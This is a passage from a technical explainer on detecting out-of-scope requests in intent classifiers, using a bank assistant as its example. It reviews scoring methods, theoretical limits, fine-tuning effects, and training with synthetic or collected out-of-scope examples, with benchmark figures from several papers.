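Both papers measure the prediction rejection ratio by removing the most doubtful decisions first and tracking F1 on the rest. A ratio of 0 means this works no better than removing decisions at random, and 1 means all the errors are removed before any correct decisions. On CLINC150, with a threshold that accepts 10% of OOD requests, Erlygin and Zaytsev report 0.73 for HolUE, 0.52 for ambiguity of wording alone and 0.15 for distance from the threshold.

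In the MPRisk paper, the corresponding figures are 0.71 for MPRisk and 0.69 for HolUE, but softmax confidence, which the earlier paper did not test, reaches 0.68. MPRisk scores only 0.14 with equal weights, so its performance on this dataset depends almost entirely on tuning the weights.

Neither method gives reliable probabilities for intents. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and observed rates of error, was 0.254 for MPRisk and 0.240 for HolUE on CLINC150. Estimates that are off by about 25 percentage points on average can help decide which requests a person should check first, but they can't support a rule that rejects payments at a 2% risk. Both papers used CLINC150's own OOD requests as the unknown examples, so neither tested near requests.

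### Questions, human agents and logs

A system can also use two thresholds, acting on requests that score above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one, and asking the user about those in between. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.70, the assistant would act on two of the ten requests in the first section's table, which score above 0.9, and ask about the four that score between 0.74 and 0.81. Two of those four are the near requests that a single threshold of 0.70 wrongly accepted, so asking about them prevents two wrong actions. The other two questions are unnecessary.

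For the water bill question, the assistant might ask, "Do you want to know the amount of a bill, pay a bill, or do something else?" The last option is essential because the user wants neither of the others. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* recommends clarifying questions to raise containment, but warns that a list of supported intents is a poor reply to an OOD request. It gives no figures on how often clarifying questions succeed.

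A human agent can handle many near requests that the assistant can't, since the company often offers the service in question. But low confidence doesn't always mean that a request needs a person. In the paper's example, customers use many of the same words for the retirement account intent and the intent for requesting an agent, so the top score can be low for a request that the system could have answered. Some systems send uncertain requests to a language model instead of a person.

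Developers can also log rejected requests and look for intents worth adding. In the second mix above, the log would contain 450 in-scope requests, 95 far ones and 450 near ones. Another 450 near requests would be missing because the assistant accepted them and ran the wrong code. Developers therefore need to check a sample of accepted requests too.

### Rejection after adding an intent

Adding an intent can make the detector worse at rejecting other OOD requests. Prajapati and Pushp trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on five datasets and then taught it new intents from five examples each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights, trains a small set of additional ones, and can run on a phone or smart speaker. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrongly accepted OOD requests that were assigned to the new intents, and the share expected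 by chance.

| Dataset | AUROC before, softmax confidence | AUROC after, softmax confidence | AUROC after, Mahalanobis | Errors landing on new intents | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.970 | 68.1% | 3.3% |
| BANKING77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.878 | 53.5% | 7.7% |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.868 | 55.0% | 9.3% |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 0.874 | 89.6% | 33.3% |
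| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 0.847 | 32.0% | 9.8% |

Softmax confidence got worse on every dataset, and the new intents accounted for far more than their share of the errors. If a bank adds bill_due this way, its assistant might start giving due dates to people who asked for something else.

Prajapati and Pushp also tried resetting the threshold using only in-scope requests. This could bring the share of in-scope requests accepted back to 95%, but it cannot restore the AUROC, so the detector would remain worse at telling in-scope requests from OOD ones.

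Switching to Mahalanobis distance helped much more. When Prajapati and Pushp used it both before and after adding the new intents, AUROC fell by only 0.004 on CLINC150 and 0.091 on SNIPS, so most of the drop was specific to softmax confidence. They claim a clear improvement on only three of the five datasets, because the confidence intervals overlap for BANKING77 and HWU64. The distance calculation took about 2 milliseconds per request on one processor core.

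Even with the new score, accuracy on the original intents fell by 8 to 31 points across the datasets. The paper's claim that in-scope accuracy is preserved seems to refer to the newly taught intents.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

A detector that uses only the latest message can misjudge a follow-up. "And the water one?" fits no intent by itself, but after a question about how much an electricity bill is, it clearly means bill_balance. *Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this history helps on STAR, a dataset of task-oriented dialogues with 150 intents and about six earlier turns per request.

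Adding dialogue history raised softmax confidence's OOD F1 from 0.141 to 0.197 and its F1 on supported intents from 0.173 to 0.410. It raised ADB's OOD F1 from 0.176 to 0.206 on the full dataset, but lowered it from 0.213 to 0.182 when Lang and colleagues halved the training data. History therefore helps mainly with identifying supported requests, and OOD scores remain low even with it.

Long histories also contain irrelevant material. Lang and colleagues' system, Caro, summarizes the conversation twice, once weighting all words equally and once with learned weights, and trains the encoder to keep what the two summaries share. Caro reached an OOD F1 of 0.548, which fell to 0.494 without this part of the training.

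Most of Caro's lead comes from unlabelled conversations. A first version of the detector picks out likely OOD requests from them, and a second version trains on those. Without this step, Caro's OOD F1 was 0.215, slightly below DA-ADB's 0.229. The test favoured this step because the unlabelled data included every OOD request from the training set, and a real log would probably have a smaller share of OOD requests. Some of STAR's OOD requests are labelled "ambiguous", and a clarifying question may be a better response to those than a rejection.

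### Data from company assistants

Company data is messier than public datasets. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* describes customers who provide many examples for some intents, very few for others, and often no OOD examples. Their intents overlap, and their users misspell words and use slang and emojis. Product names can also cause errors in detectors that rely on single words. If a phone shop lists "galaxy" as a synonym for "cell phone", such a detector may accept a sentence about stars.

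The platform's own method lowers the classifier's confidence when a request lies far from its nearest training example, and then applies the threshold. It rejected 79.3% of OOD requests on average across all the paper's datasets, but 54.9% on three datasets chosen to resemble real company data. Its FPR95 was 27.2% overall and 71.0% on those three datasets.

The paper also compares this method with a classifier that treats OOD as one more intent. That classifier rejected 92.8% of near requests but only 32.7% of far ones, whereas detectors usually reject more far requests than near ones. Its training data included near requests from the same held-out intents as the test, and few or no far ones. The platform's method rejected 80.8% of near requests and 71.4% of far ones. The paper describes the two as on par for near requests, although the OOD F1 scores were 0.908 for the extra-intent classifier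 and 0.763 for the platform's method.

Before launch, the developers ran the new method on 10% of live traffic for months without showing users the results. They measured how much the confidence scores changed, not whether the rejections were correct. Customers had written rules that depended on those scores, such as when to ask a follow-up question or call an agent, and a large change would have broken them. For more than 85% of requests, the top confidence changed by less than 10%.

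## Why a classifier trained on known intents misses close unfamiliar ones

An encoder trained only on the supported intents can give an unsupported request the same embedding as a supported one, and no score or threshold can then separate the two. This is most likely to happen with near OOD requests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mostly with experiments on photographs. Even with a perfect encoder, example requests would not show where an intent ends.

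### How a feature gets lost

The bank assistant has to tell bill_balance, pay_bill and pin_change apart. Two features of a request are enough: whether it concerns a bill or a PIN, and whether it is a question or an order. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The training loss measures only how well the classifier separates the known intents. An encoder that records those two features and nothing else can bring the loss close to zero.
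2. No training request asks when a bill is due, so the loss gives the encoder no reason to record whether a question is about an amount or a date.
3. "How much is my water bill" and "what day is my water bill due" are both questions about a bill, so this encoder gives them the same embedding h.
4. Every distance score is a function of h, and so are the logits and every confidence score. All of them give the two requests the same value.

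A classifier might instead use the words "how much" as a cue for bill_balance, since they rarely appear in requests to pay. The due-date question would then score lower for bill_balance. But the rule "any question about a bill" fits the training data equally well, so the loss does not favour the narrower rule.

The gradient of the loss shows how little guidance the encoder gets. For a request with correct intent y, the gradient with respect to h is

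∂L/∂h = Σ (p_k − t_k) w_k,

where the sum runs over the intents, w_k is the final layer's weight vector for intent k, and t_k is 1 for the correct intent and 0 for the others. The numbers p_k − t_k add up to zero, so anything that all the weight vectors have in common cancels out. With three intents, the loss can push h in at most two directions, even if the embedding has 768. A pretrained encoder may already record dates in some of the other directions. Fine-tuning can leave that information in place, but it can also shrink or overwrite it, because all directions depend on the same network weights.

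A feature's usefulness depends on the list of intents. Zhang and colleagues' banking test holds out bill_due, and none of its ten supported intents concerns a date, judging by their names. Their credit card test keeps expiration_date, so representing dates helps to separate the supported intents there. The full list of 150 CLINC150 intents includes both bill_due and bill_balance, and Larson and colleagues' BERT, trained on all 150, classified 96.2% of supported requests correctly. That figure covers all the intents, not just this pair, but it suggests that BERT can represent the difference between the two when the labels require it.

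A longer list of known intents should therefore preserve more features. But it also puts more centres near any OOD request, and in Talur and colleagues' experiments, detection got worse as the list grew.

### The oracle test

The embeddings of in-scope and OOD requests usually overlap only partly. No score computed from the embedding h has a higher AUROC than the ratio of the two densities, p_in(h) / p_OOD(h). Developers cannot compute this ratio without OOD examples, but researchers who have such examples can approximate it.

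Li and colleagues estimated the irreducible error in OOD detection for four image networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the embeddings of both in-distribution and OOD pictures, then tested it on held-out pictures. Their estimate is the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1, and they attribute this error to indistinguishable features. On difficult OOD sets, even the oracle could not separate the two kinds of picture cleanly.

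This estimate may be too high, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a more flexible one would find. It also covers only the last layer before the output, and earlier layers may retain more.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the water bill example, Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur and legs. In a plot of the embedding's two main directions, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

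However, they report no oracle result for the dogs. An AUROC near 0.5 means that Mahalanobis distance fails to separate the dogs from the cats, but the two could still differ in a direction the plot doesn't show.

### Differences that the distance score buries

The OOD score can also miss a difference that the embedding contains. Li and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features, which are directions that don't help detect the OOD inputs in question but still count towards the distance.

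This effect can be large. Suppose embeddings have 768 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and near OOD requests differ from in-scope ones by three standard deviations in the direction that encodes dates and not at all in the others. Squared distance along that direction alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. Over all 768 directions, the shift adds an average of 9 to a total whose standard deviation is about 39, so the AUROC falls to 0.56.

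A far request probably differs in many directions. If it is off by only half a standard deviation in each of the 768 directions, it adds 192 to the total, and the AUROC is above 0.99. The score can therefore be excellent on far requests and almost useless on near ones, even though the encoder's output contains the information needed to detect both.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined in-distribution and OOD embeddings. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

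This selection requires the OOD data, and it doesn't transfer to other kinds of OOD data. With one of the transformers, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on pictures of plants and animals. Two refinements of Mahalanobis distance that use only in-distribution data gave the transformers little or no improvement. For a bank, the direction that helps detect a due-date question may be useless for detecting "can I open a joint account".

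### Uncertainty about the intent and uncertainty about support

Confidence scores have a further problem. The probability that request x has supported intent k is a product:

P(k | x) = P(supported | x) × P(k | x, supported).

Every training request is supported, so the classifier learns which intent a supported request has, but not whether a request is supported. Li and colleagues call uncertainty about the intent "label uncertainty" and uncertainty about whether the request is supported "OOD uncertainty". "Sort out my electricity bill" could be bill_balance or pay_bill, so its softmax confidence might be 0.5 although the bank almost certainly supports it. An unsupported question about a due date can score 0.97. Wu and colleagues found both kinds of error on CLINC150.

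Image classifiers are often unsure how to label legitimate inputs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. The networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other in-distribution ones. Confidence scores separated the multi-class pictures from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The networks also often made the opposite error, assigning pictures of striped textures to a known class with high confidence. All the confidence scores performed close to chance on these pictures. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across fourteen networks and three OOD sets.

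Some researchers try to isolate uncertainty that comes from limited training data, for instance by training several classifiers and measuring how much they disagree. But with enough in-scope data, the classifiers will agree with one another, possibly on the wrong answer for an OOD input. Li and colleagues tested a related method on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. This suggests that disagreement is unlikely to become a better warning sign if a bank collects more examples of its existing intents.

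### The test on text

Li and colleagues include one experiment on language. They used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, with 96.3% accuracy. The out-of-distribution sets were SNLI, which has sentence pairs based on image captions, and QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

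Their main text reports an FPR95 above 0.95 for SNLI and above 0.92 for QNLI. The detailed results in their appendix range from 0.950 to 0.957 for SNLI, but only from 0.826 to 0.884 for QNLI. In both sets of results, the detectors accepted most of the OOD text. Random scoring would give an FPR95 of 0.95, so the detectors did no better than chance on SNLI.

That may be the right outcome for SNLI, which has the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Its captions are new material for a familiar task, like a known intent in new wording, so a classifier that labels them correctly need not reject them. QNLI is a better test because it has a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. But neither dataset resembles a new intent that is close to a known one, so for intents, the lost-feature argument rests more on reasoning and an analogy with photographs than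 on direct measurement.

### Where an intent ends

Two banks could have identical training requests for bill_balance, all asking how much a bill is. At the first bank, the label's code reads out the amount. At the second, it opens the whole bill, including the amount, due date and payment history. "What day is my water bill due" is therefore OOD at the first bank but in-scope at the second.

A training algorithm that uses only the requests and their labels must treat the two banks alike, so it will give the due-date question the same score at both. With the same threshold, it will be wrong at one of them. Better features don't solve this, because even an encoder that perfectly distinguishes amounts from dates has no information about whether the difference matters to the bank.

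Modelling in-scope requests more accurately does not guarantee better OOD detection. Li and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1. In-scope inputs have a mean of 0 and OOD inputs a mean of 2. A score based on the exact in-scope distribution rates inputs near 0 as most likely to be in scope and has an AUROC of 0.86. A score that rates lower numbers as more likely to be in scope describes the in-scope data very badly but reaches 0.92. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would fall to 0.08. The best score depends on where the OOD inputs are, which cannot be learned from the in-scope data.

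The known intents give a classifier some guidance about what counts as a new one. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) make this point about photographs in *Open-Set Recognition*. A classifier trained on 100 species of bird has many examples of how one species differs from another, so it can reasonably learn what counts as a new species. A classifier trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks has no such pattern to learn, so it's unclear whether a bicycle is a new class or an unusual example of a known one.

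By the same reasoning, BANKING77's intents should give a better idea of how broad each intent is than the bank assistant's three. A list that separates card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate implies that small differences matter. But developers don't divide every subject equally finely, so a list can have ten narrow intents about cards and one broad intent about bills. Developers could write down what each intent excludes, but a classifier trained only on labelled examples cannot use that description.

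### What learnability theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask when any algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed. They call OOD detection learnable if one algorithm, trained on n in-scope examples and no OOD ones, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0.

Here S is the training data, A(S) is the detector the algorithm produces, R is a detector's expected loss, and inf R(h) is the lowest expected loss any available detector h can approach. The same bound must hold for every combination of in-scope and OOD data under consideration.

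Their results show that overlap can make this impossible. Overlap means that some inputs can come from either source. The two-word message "water bill" is an example, since some people who send it want the amount and others the due date. Suppose 2% of supported requests and 20% of OOD requests take exactly this form:

| OOD share of all requests | Errors if the system accepts "water bill" | Errors if it rejects "water bill" |
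|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% of all requests | 1.9% of all requests |
| 20% | 4.0% of all requests | 1.6% of all requests |

Accepting is better in the first case and rejecting in the second, but the training data is the same in both. An algorithm trained without OOD requests therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Fang and colleagues prove that if OOD requests can make up any share of the traffic, learnability requires a single detector that makes almost no errors on either OOD or supported requests. A detector can avoid all errors on OOD requests by rejecting everything, or all errors on supported requests by accepting everything and classifying it perfectly, but no detector can come close to doing both where the two kinds of request overlap.

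The theorem applies to any numerical input, including embeddings. Two requests that differ as text can still overlap as embeddings if the encoder discards the feature that distinguishes them. This overlap violates the theorem's no-overlap condition, at least for an algorithm that works only from that encoder's output.

Fang and colleagues show that even when in-scope and OOD data don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if OOD data may lie anywhere outside the in-scope region, including right beside it. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Short text messages meet that condition, but there are far too many of them for the guarantee to mean much in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker standard, non-uniform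 learnability, and also finds cases without overlap in which detection is not learnable.

Fang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed in-scope distribution and a bounded set of inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to the best on supported data and on every type of OOD data considered. A bank could plausibly meet this condition if the only OOD requests were about sport and luggage, but it would be much harder to meet if they could include any billing question the bank doesn't support. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can be learnable for far OOD images, whose labels and styles both differ clearly from the training data.

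These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of data, not the error rate of a particular assistant. A detector can do well on CLINC150 with no guarantee of doing equally well elsewhere.

### Shared words as an explanation

A simpler explanation for the errors on near intents is that the classifier reacts to shared words, such as "bill". Zhang and colleagues tested this on the banking domain with a RoBERTa model trained on all the available examples of the supported intents. It tended to confuse each held-out intent with just one or two supported ones.

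They counted the words, excluding function words, that the two intents shared in each of the three most frequently confused pairs. For bill_due and bill_balance, the most common was "bill" with a count of 60, followed by "pay", "need", "know" and "due" with counts of 7 to 9. They then replaced the five most common shared words for each pair with RoBERTa's mask token and ran the classifier again. Most of the confusions remained. For example, RoBERTa still assigned the masked bill_due question described earlier to bill_balance with a confidence of 0.84.

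This is evidence against shared keywords as the main cause. It also fits the lost-feature argument, because the classifier made the error even though that request contained the words "what day". No supported intent in the test depends on those words, so training did little to make the classifier use them.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because "my water" also remained visible, and those words alone suggest a household bill. Zhang and colleagues do not report masking the same number of other words for comparison, so some of the confidence may be how RoBERTa usually responds to sentences with masked words. They also did not test whether the embeddings of the two intents were separable, which is what the lost-feature argument is about.

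### Better classifiers

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting new ones. The opposite might be expected if training on known classes discards information needed to detect new ones. They trained three methods on standard image datasets, holding out some classes, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the new ones.

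That figure pools several datasets, and some of them, such as handwritten digits, are easy in both respects. A comparison of different networks on ImageNet avoids this problem. The correlation there was 0.88 for new classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones.

Their best evidence comes from training one type of network in different ways. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, longer training, more varied images and other standard improvements raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.577 to 0.827, although the network still had no information about the new classes. A weak classifier evidently loses much information that a better one would retain, so poor training causes some of the errors that look like a fundamental limit.

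The gap between close and distant classes remained, as these AUROCs for the largest logit show:

| Dataset | Distant new classes | Close new classes |
|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| aircraft | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 | 0.728 |

In the bird and aircraft cases, the training classes show clearly how finely to divide the subject, but close classes were still harder by 8 to 9 points.

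Li and colleagues also find, across 54 networks, that detection generally improves with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, however, results vary more and depend heavily on the pretraining data.

### What pretraining keeps and fine-tuning changes

An encoder has already been pretrained on other text when developers train it on their intents. RoBERTa's pretraining text almost certainly includes people asking when bills are due, so RoBERTa may represent dates even if the intents don't require it to. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on inputs similar to the OOD ones makes the problem less severe. Networks whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, did much better on those pictures than other networks of similar accuracy. Increasing scale alone helped slowly, and Li and colleagues' largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data,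 still had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD by the oracle test.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. The far test used newsgroup posts as the known data and sentence pairs from RTE, a dataset about logical inference, as the out-of-distribution data. The near test split a set of news articles into known and unknown categories. One of the training methods, TAPT, continues pretraining on the in-distribution text before standard fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

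| Training of RoBERTa | Far FPR95, Mahalanobis | Near AUROC, Mahalanobis | Near AUROC, nearest neighbour | Near FPR95, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond pretraining | 0% | 0.550 | 0.816 | 84.5% |
| cross-entropy | 28.5% | 0.877 | 0.925 | 46.5% |
| TAPT | 35.2% | 0.876 | 0.918 | 51.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection of far intents worse and detection of near intents better. With contrastive fine-tuning, the FPR95 for far intents was 24.8%. That method's results for near intents match those for cross-entropy to every decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

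Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the embeddings are arranged. Before fine-tuning, each dataset formed one tight cluster, so text from another dataset lay well outside it. The news categories all shared a cluster, and their centres were on average only 3 degrees apart in direction. After one round of fine-tuning, the centres were 89 degrees apart. Known and unknown categories were also much easier to separate, while text from other datasets tended to fall between the new clusters.

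A bank may gain less from using its encoder without fine-tuning than the far result suggests. Newsgroup posts differ from RTE's sentence pairs in format and style as well as subject, but a bank's far requests are short messages much like its supported ones.

The near result is harder to reconcile with the lost-feature argument, because fine-tuning on known categories improved the detection of unknown ones. This is probably because the encoder has to represent an article's topic to separate the known news categories, and an unknown category also differs by topic. The bank assistant has no comparable reason to represent dates. Fine-tuning should therefore help when a new intent differs from the known ones in the same way that they differ from one another, and it may do harm when the new intent differs in another way. BANKING77's random split probably contains both cases, and Zhang and colleagues'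 hand-picked pairs are likely to contain more of the second.

Comparing the two distance scores also shows whether the embeddings lack a feature or one score fails to detect it. Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550 on the near test, while the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.816 on the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained the difference between the categories, but Mahalanobis distance largely missed it. Someone who tried only that distance could have concluded that pretraining had not supplied the necessary features.

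Keeping the pretrained encoder fixed and training only a final layer makes the classifier less accurate. When Uppaal and colleagues did this on the newsgroup data, the best version reached 61% accuracy after 100 rounds of training, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 86% after ten. Stopping fine-tuning early is a partial compromise. On the far test, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.955 after one round of TAPT's final fine-tuning and 0.919 after ten. A system could also keep a second, unmodified encoder for detection, but the unmodified encoder did worse than the fine-tuned one on the near test.

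### How much of the error is irreducible for intents

Li and colleagues use "irreducible" to describe errors relative to one trained encoder. If that encoder gives bill_due and bill_balance the same embedding, no new score based on its embeddings can separate them. Their experiments don't show how often this happens with intents, because they include no oracle for intent data. A simple test would be to fine-tune an encoder on the ten supported banking intents, then train a linear classifier to separate its embeddings of bill_due from those of bill_balance. A high AUROC would mean that a better score could remove many of the errors. A low AUROC would suggest that the encoder is the problem, although a more flexible classifier might still find a difference.

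The available results suggest that the embeddings lose only some of the differences between supported requests and near unsupported ones. In the 5-shot banking test, RoBERTa with softmax confidence rejected more than three quarters of the near unsupported requests and classified most supported ones correctly. It could not have done this if the embeddings had lost all of those differences.

Most of the remaining error is probably reducible if developers can change the encoder or its training data. People can tell "how much" from "what day", and BERT apparently can too when it is trained on both intents. Training on examples of due-date questions would make the encoder more likely to represent dates, though Li and colleagues find that adding a class of OOD examples helps mainly with inputs that resemble those examples.

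The bank has to decide how broad each intent is and state this through labels, descriptions or examples of what to exclude. The text itself is insufficient only when a message is ambiguous. If a customer types only "water bill", no encoder can determine from those words whether the customer wants the amount or the due date, so the assistant has to use the earlier conversation or ask.

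## Training with invented or collected unfamiliar requests

The detectors described so far learn mainly from supported requests, but developers can also train on requests the system should reject. If due-date questions appear in the training data with their own label, an encoder that discards dates can no longer bring the loss close to zero. Training on OOD examples can therefore change what the encoder represents, which a new score or threshold cannot do.

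### Three ways to use OOD examples

With an extra class, the final layer has K+1 outputs instead of K, and the OOD examples are labeled "none of these". The bank assistant would have a fourth logit and would reject any request for which that logit was highest, so it would not need a threshold.

A separate in-or-out classifier makes one decision, whether the system supports the request. Requests that pass go to the ordinary intent classifier.

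Outlier exposure keeps the K intents and trains the classifier to be unsure about the OOD examples. Li and colleagues write its loss as the usual cross-entropy plus a second term:

L = E_in[−log p_y] + α × E_OOD[−(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K)].

E_in and E_OOD are averages over the in-scope and OOD examples, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when every intent has probability 1/K. With three intents, its minimum is log 3, or 1.10, while the water bill question, with a softmax confidence of 0.97, would give a value of 2.86. The system still needs a confidence threshold after training.

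### Larson and colleagues' comparison

Larson and colleagues compared the first two methods with a plain threshold on CLINC150. They split the OOD requests by writing prompt, so the training and test examples came from different prompts. These are the results for BERT, in percent:

| Method | OOD training examples | In-scope accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| threshold on softmax confidence | none | 96.2 | 52.3 |
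| extra class | 100 | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| extra class | 250 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| separate classifier, 1,000 in-scope examples | 250 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| separate classifier, 15,000 in-scope examples | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 |

With 100 OOD training examples, the extra class did worse than the threshold. With 250, it did better, with almost no loss of accuracy. Larson and colleagues attribute such gains to the larger share of OOD examples in the training data, because several classifiers also improved when trained on fewer in-scope examples instead. That explanation doesn't fit BERT well. Halving its in-scope data raised recall only from 40.3% to 40.9%, so BERT seems to have needed more varied OOD examples rather than a larger share of them.

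The Wikipedia sentences lowered BERT's recall but helped three weaker classifiers. These sentences made up 98% of the OOD examples in that test, and a classifier can tell encyclopaedia prose from short requests without learning anything about intents.

### Mixing the embeddings of known intents

Collecting OOD requests is slow, so some researchers invent them. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, invent embeddings instead of sentences. They take the embeddings h_α and h_β of two requests with different intents, draw a random number θ between 0 and 1, and compute

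h_OOD = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α.

Each mix goes into the extra class. When the mixing weight θ is close to 0 or 1, the mix is close to a real request and harder to tell from it. Each training batch contains roughly four mixes for every in-scope request, plus one sentence from public datasets of reviews and reading-comprehension questions.

The table shows OOD F1 on CLINC150 for different shares of known intents. As before, the test combines held-out intents with the dataset's own OOD requests.

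| OOD training examples | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| public sentences only | 0.369 | 0.288 | 0.483 |
| mixes only | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.804 |
| both | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.863 |

The mixes contribute far more than the public sentences, which agrees with the Wikipedia result. Replacing the public sentences with BANKING77 or StackOverflow questions changed overall accuracy by about a point or less, so their source hardly matters.

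On BANKING77, where every unfamiliar request concerns banking, the full method scored 0.801, 0.673 and 0.607. ADB's published scores are higher in all three settings, although it trains on no OOD examples. With a quarter of the intents known, even rejecting every request would score higher than the full method. The random splits differ between the two papers, but the mixes evidently give no advantage here.

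A two-dimensional example suggests why. Suppose bill_balance is centred at (0, 0) and pay_bill at (4, 0), and only the second coordinate records whether a request mentions a date. Every mix of the two centres has a second coordinate of 0, so no value of θ produces an example like a due-date question at (0.5, 2). Mixing can produce examples between known intents, but it cannot add a feature that all of them lack.

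Too many mixes can also lower accuracy. On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, accuracy dropped markedly when Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixes per batch from 400 to 5,000. They suspect that some mixes fell inside known intents. This risk is probably greater when many intents are similar, because a mix of two may fall inside a third.

Later work, including *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) and *DROID*, uses the same mixes and public sentences. *DROID* settled on about 500 of each per round of training after trying up to 16,000 mixes. It describes the mixes as lying outside the convex hull of the known clusters, meaning the smallest convex region that contains them. A mix can lie outside the hull of each individual cluster, but every mix lies inside the hull of all the known embeddings together.

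### Generating text close to the supported requests

Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, generate whole sentences. Their system has four parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each supported request into a vector and to reconstruct the request from it.
2. A generator turns random noise into vectors of the same kind.
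3. A discriminator learns to tell these from the vectors of real requests, and the generator learns to fool it, which keeps the output close to real requests.
4. An intent classifier reads the decoded sentence, and the generator also learns to make this classifier's probabilities as even as possible, so that the sentence fits no intent.

The main classifier then trains on the generated sentences as OOD examples, with a loss similar to outlier exposure. This loss rewards high entropy on those examples instead of penalising distance from uniform probabilities, so it corrects confident errors less strongly. On the water bill question, the gradient on the top logit would be 0.12, compared with 0.64 for the formula above.

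Besides CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues tested on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. They held out 310 of its 1,310 intents and trained the classifier to assign each request to one of 67 domains rather than to an intent. Many held-out requests are therefore very near the supported ones. A second Bixby test consists of chitchat and nonsense from user logs. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence. "Damaged requests" are supported requests with about half their words replaced at random.

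| OOD test set | No OOD training | Damaged requests | Generated requests | Generated, with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| Bixby, held-out intents | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Bixby, chitchat and nonsense | 0.884 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

The generator was designed to produce near OOD requests, yet it raised the AUROC by 0.101 on the far Bixby test and by only 0.012 on the near one. This may be because it produces broken sentences, such as "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get" from the CLINC150 version. A classifier can learn to flag broken sentences as OOD, which helps it detect nonsense but not a well-formed question about an unsupported service. Randomly damaged requests gave more than three quarters of the generator's improvement on the far test.

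The last column shows results from also training the autoencoder and discriminator on unlabelled requests, including some OOD ones. This produced the largest gain on the near test. Using the same unlabelled requests directly as OOD examples reduced the AUROC on the held-out Bixby intents to 0.337, worse than chance. The unlabelled data contained many supported requests, so the classifier learned to assign them low confidence.

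*OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) drops the autoencoder and generates sentences word by word. The generator receives one reward for fooling the discriminator and another for making the intent classifier uncertain. When the researchers added the two rewards, the generator sometimes repeated a single sentence, so they alternated between the rewards instead. A filter removes duplicates and sentences too similar to supported requests.

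Training on OodGAN's output raised the AUROC from 0.976 to 0.990 on ROSTD, which has few near requests, but only from 0.909 to 0.912 on CLINC150. Marek and colleagues claim a 28% relative reduction on CLINC150 in the share of in-scope requests rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD requests. They compared OodGAN with their reconstruction of Zheng and colleagues' system, and that reconstruction did worse than a classifier with no OOD training. Compared with that classifier, OodGAN reduced the share from 28.1% to 26.1%, a relative reduction of 7%.

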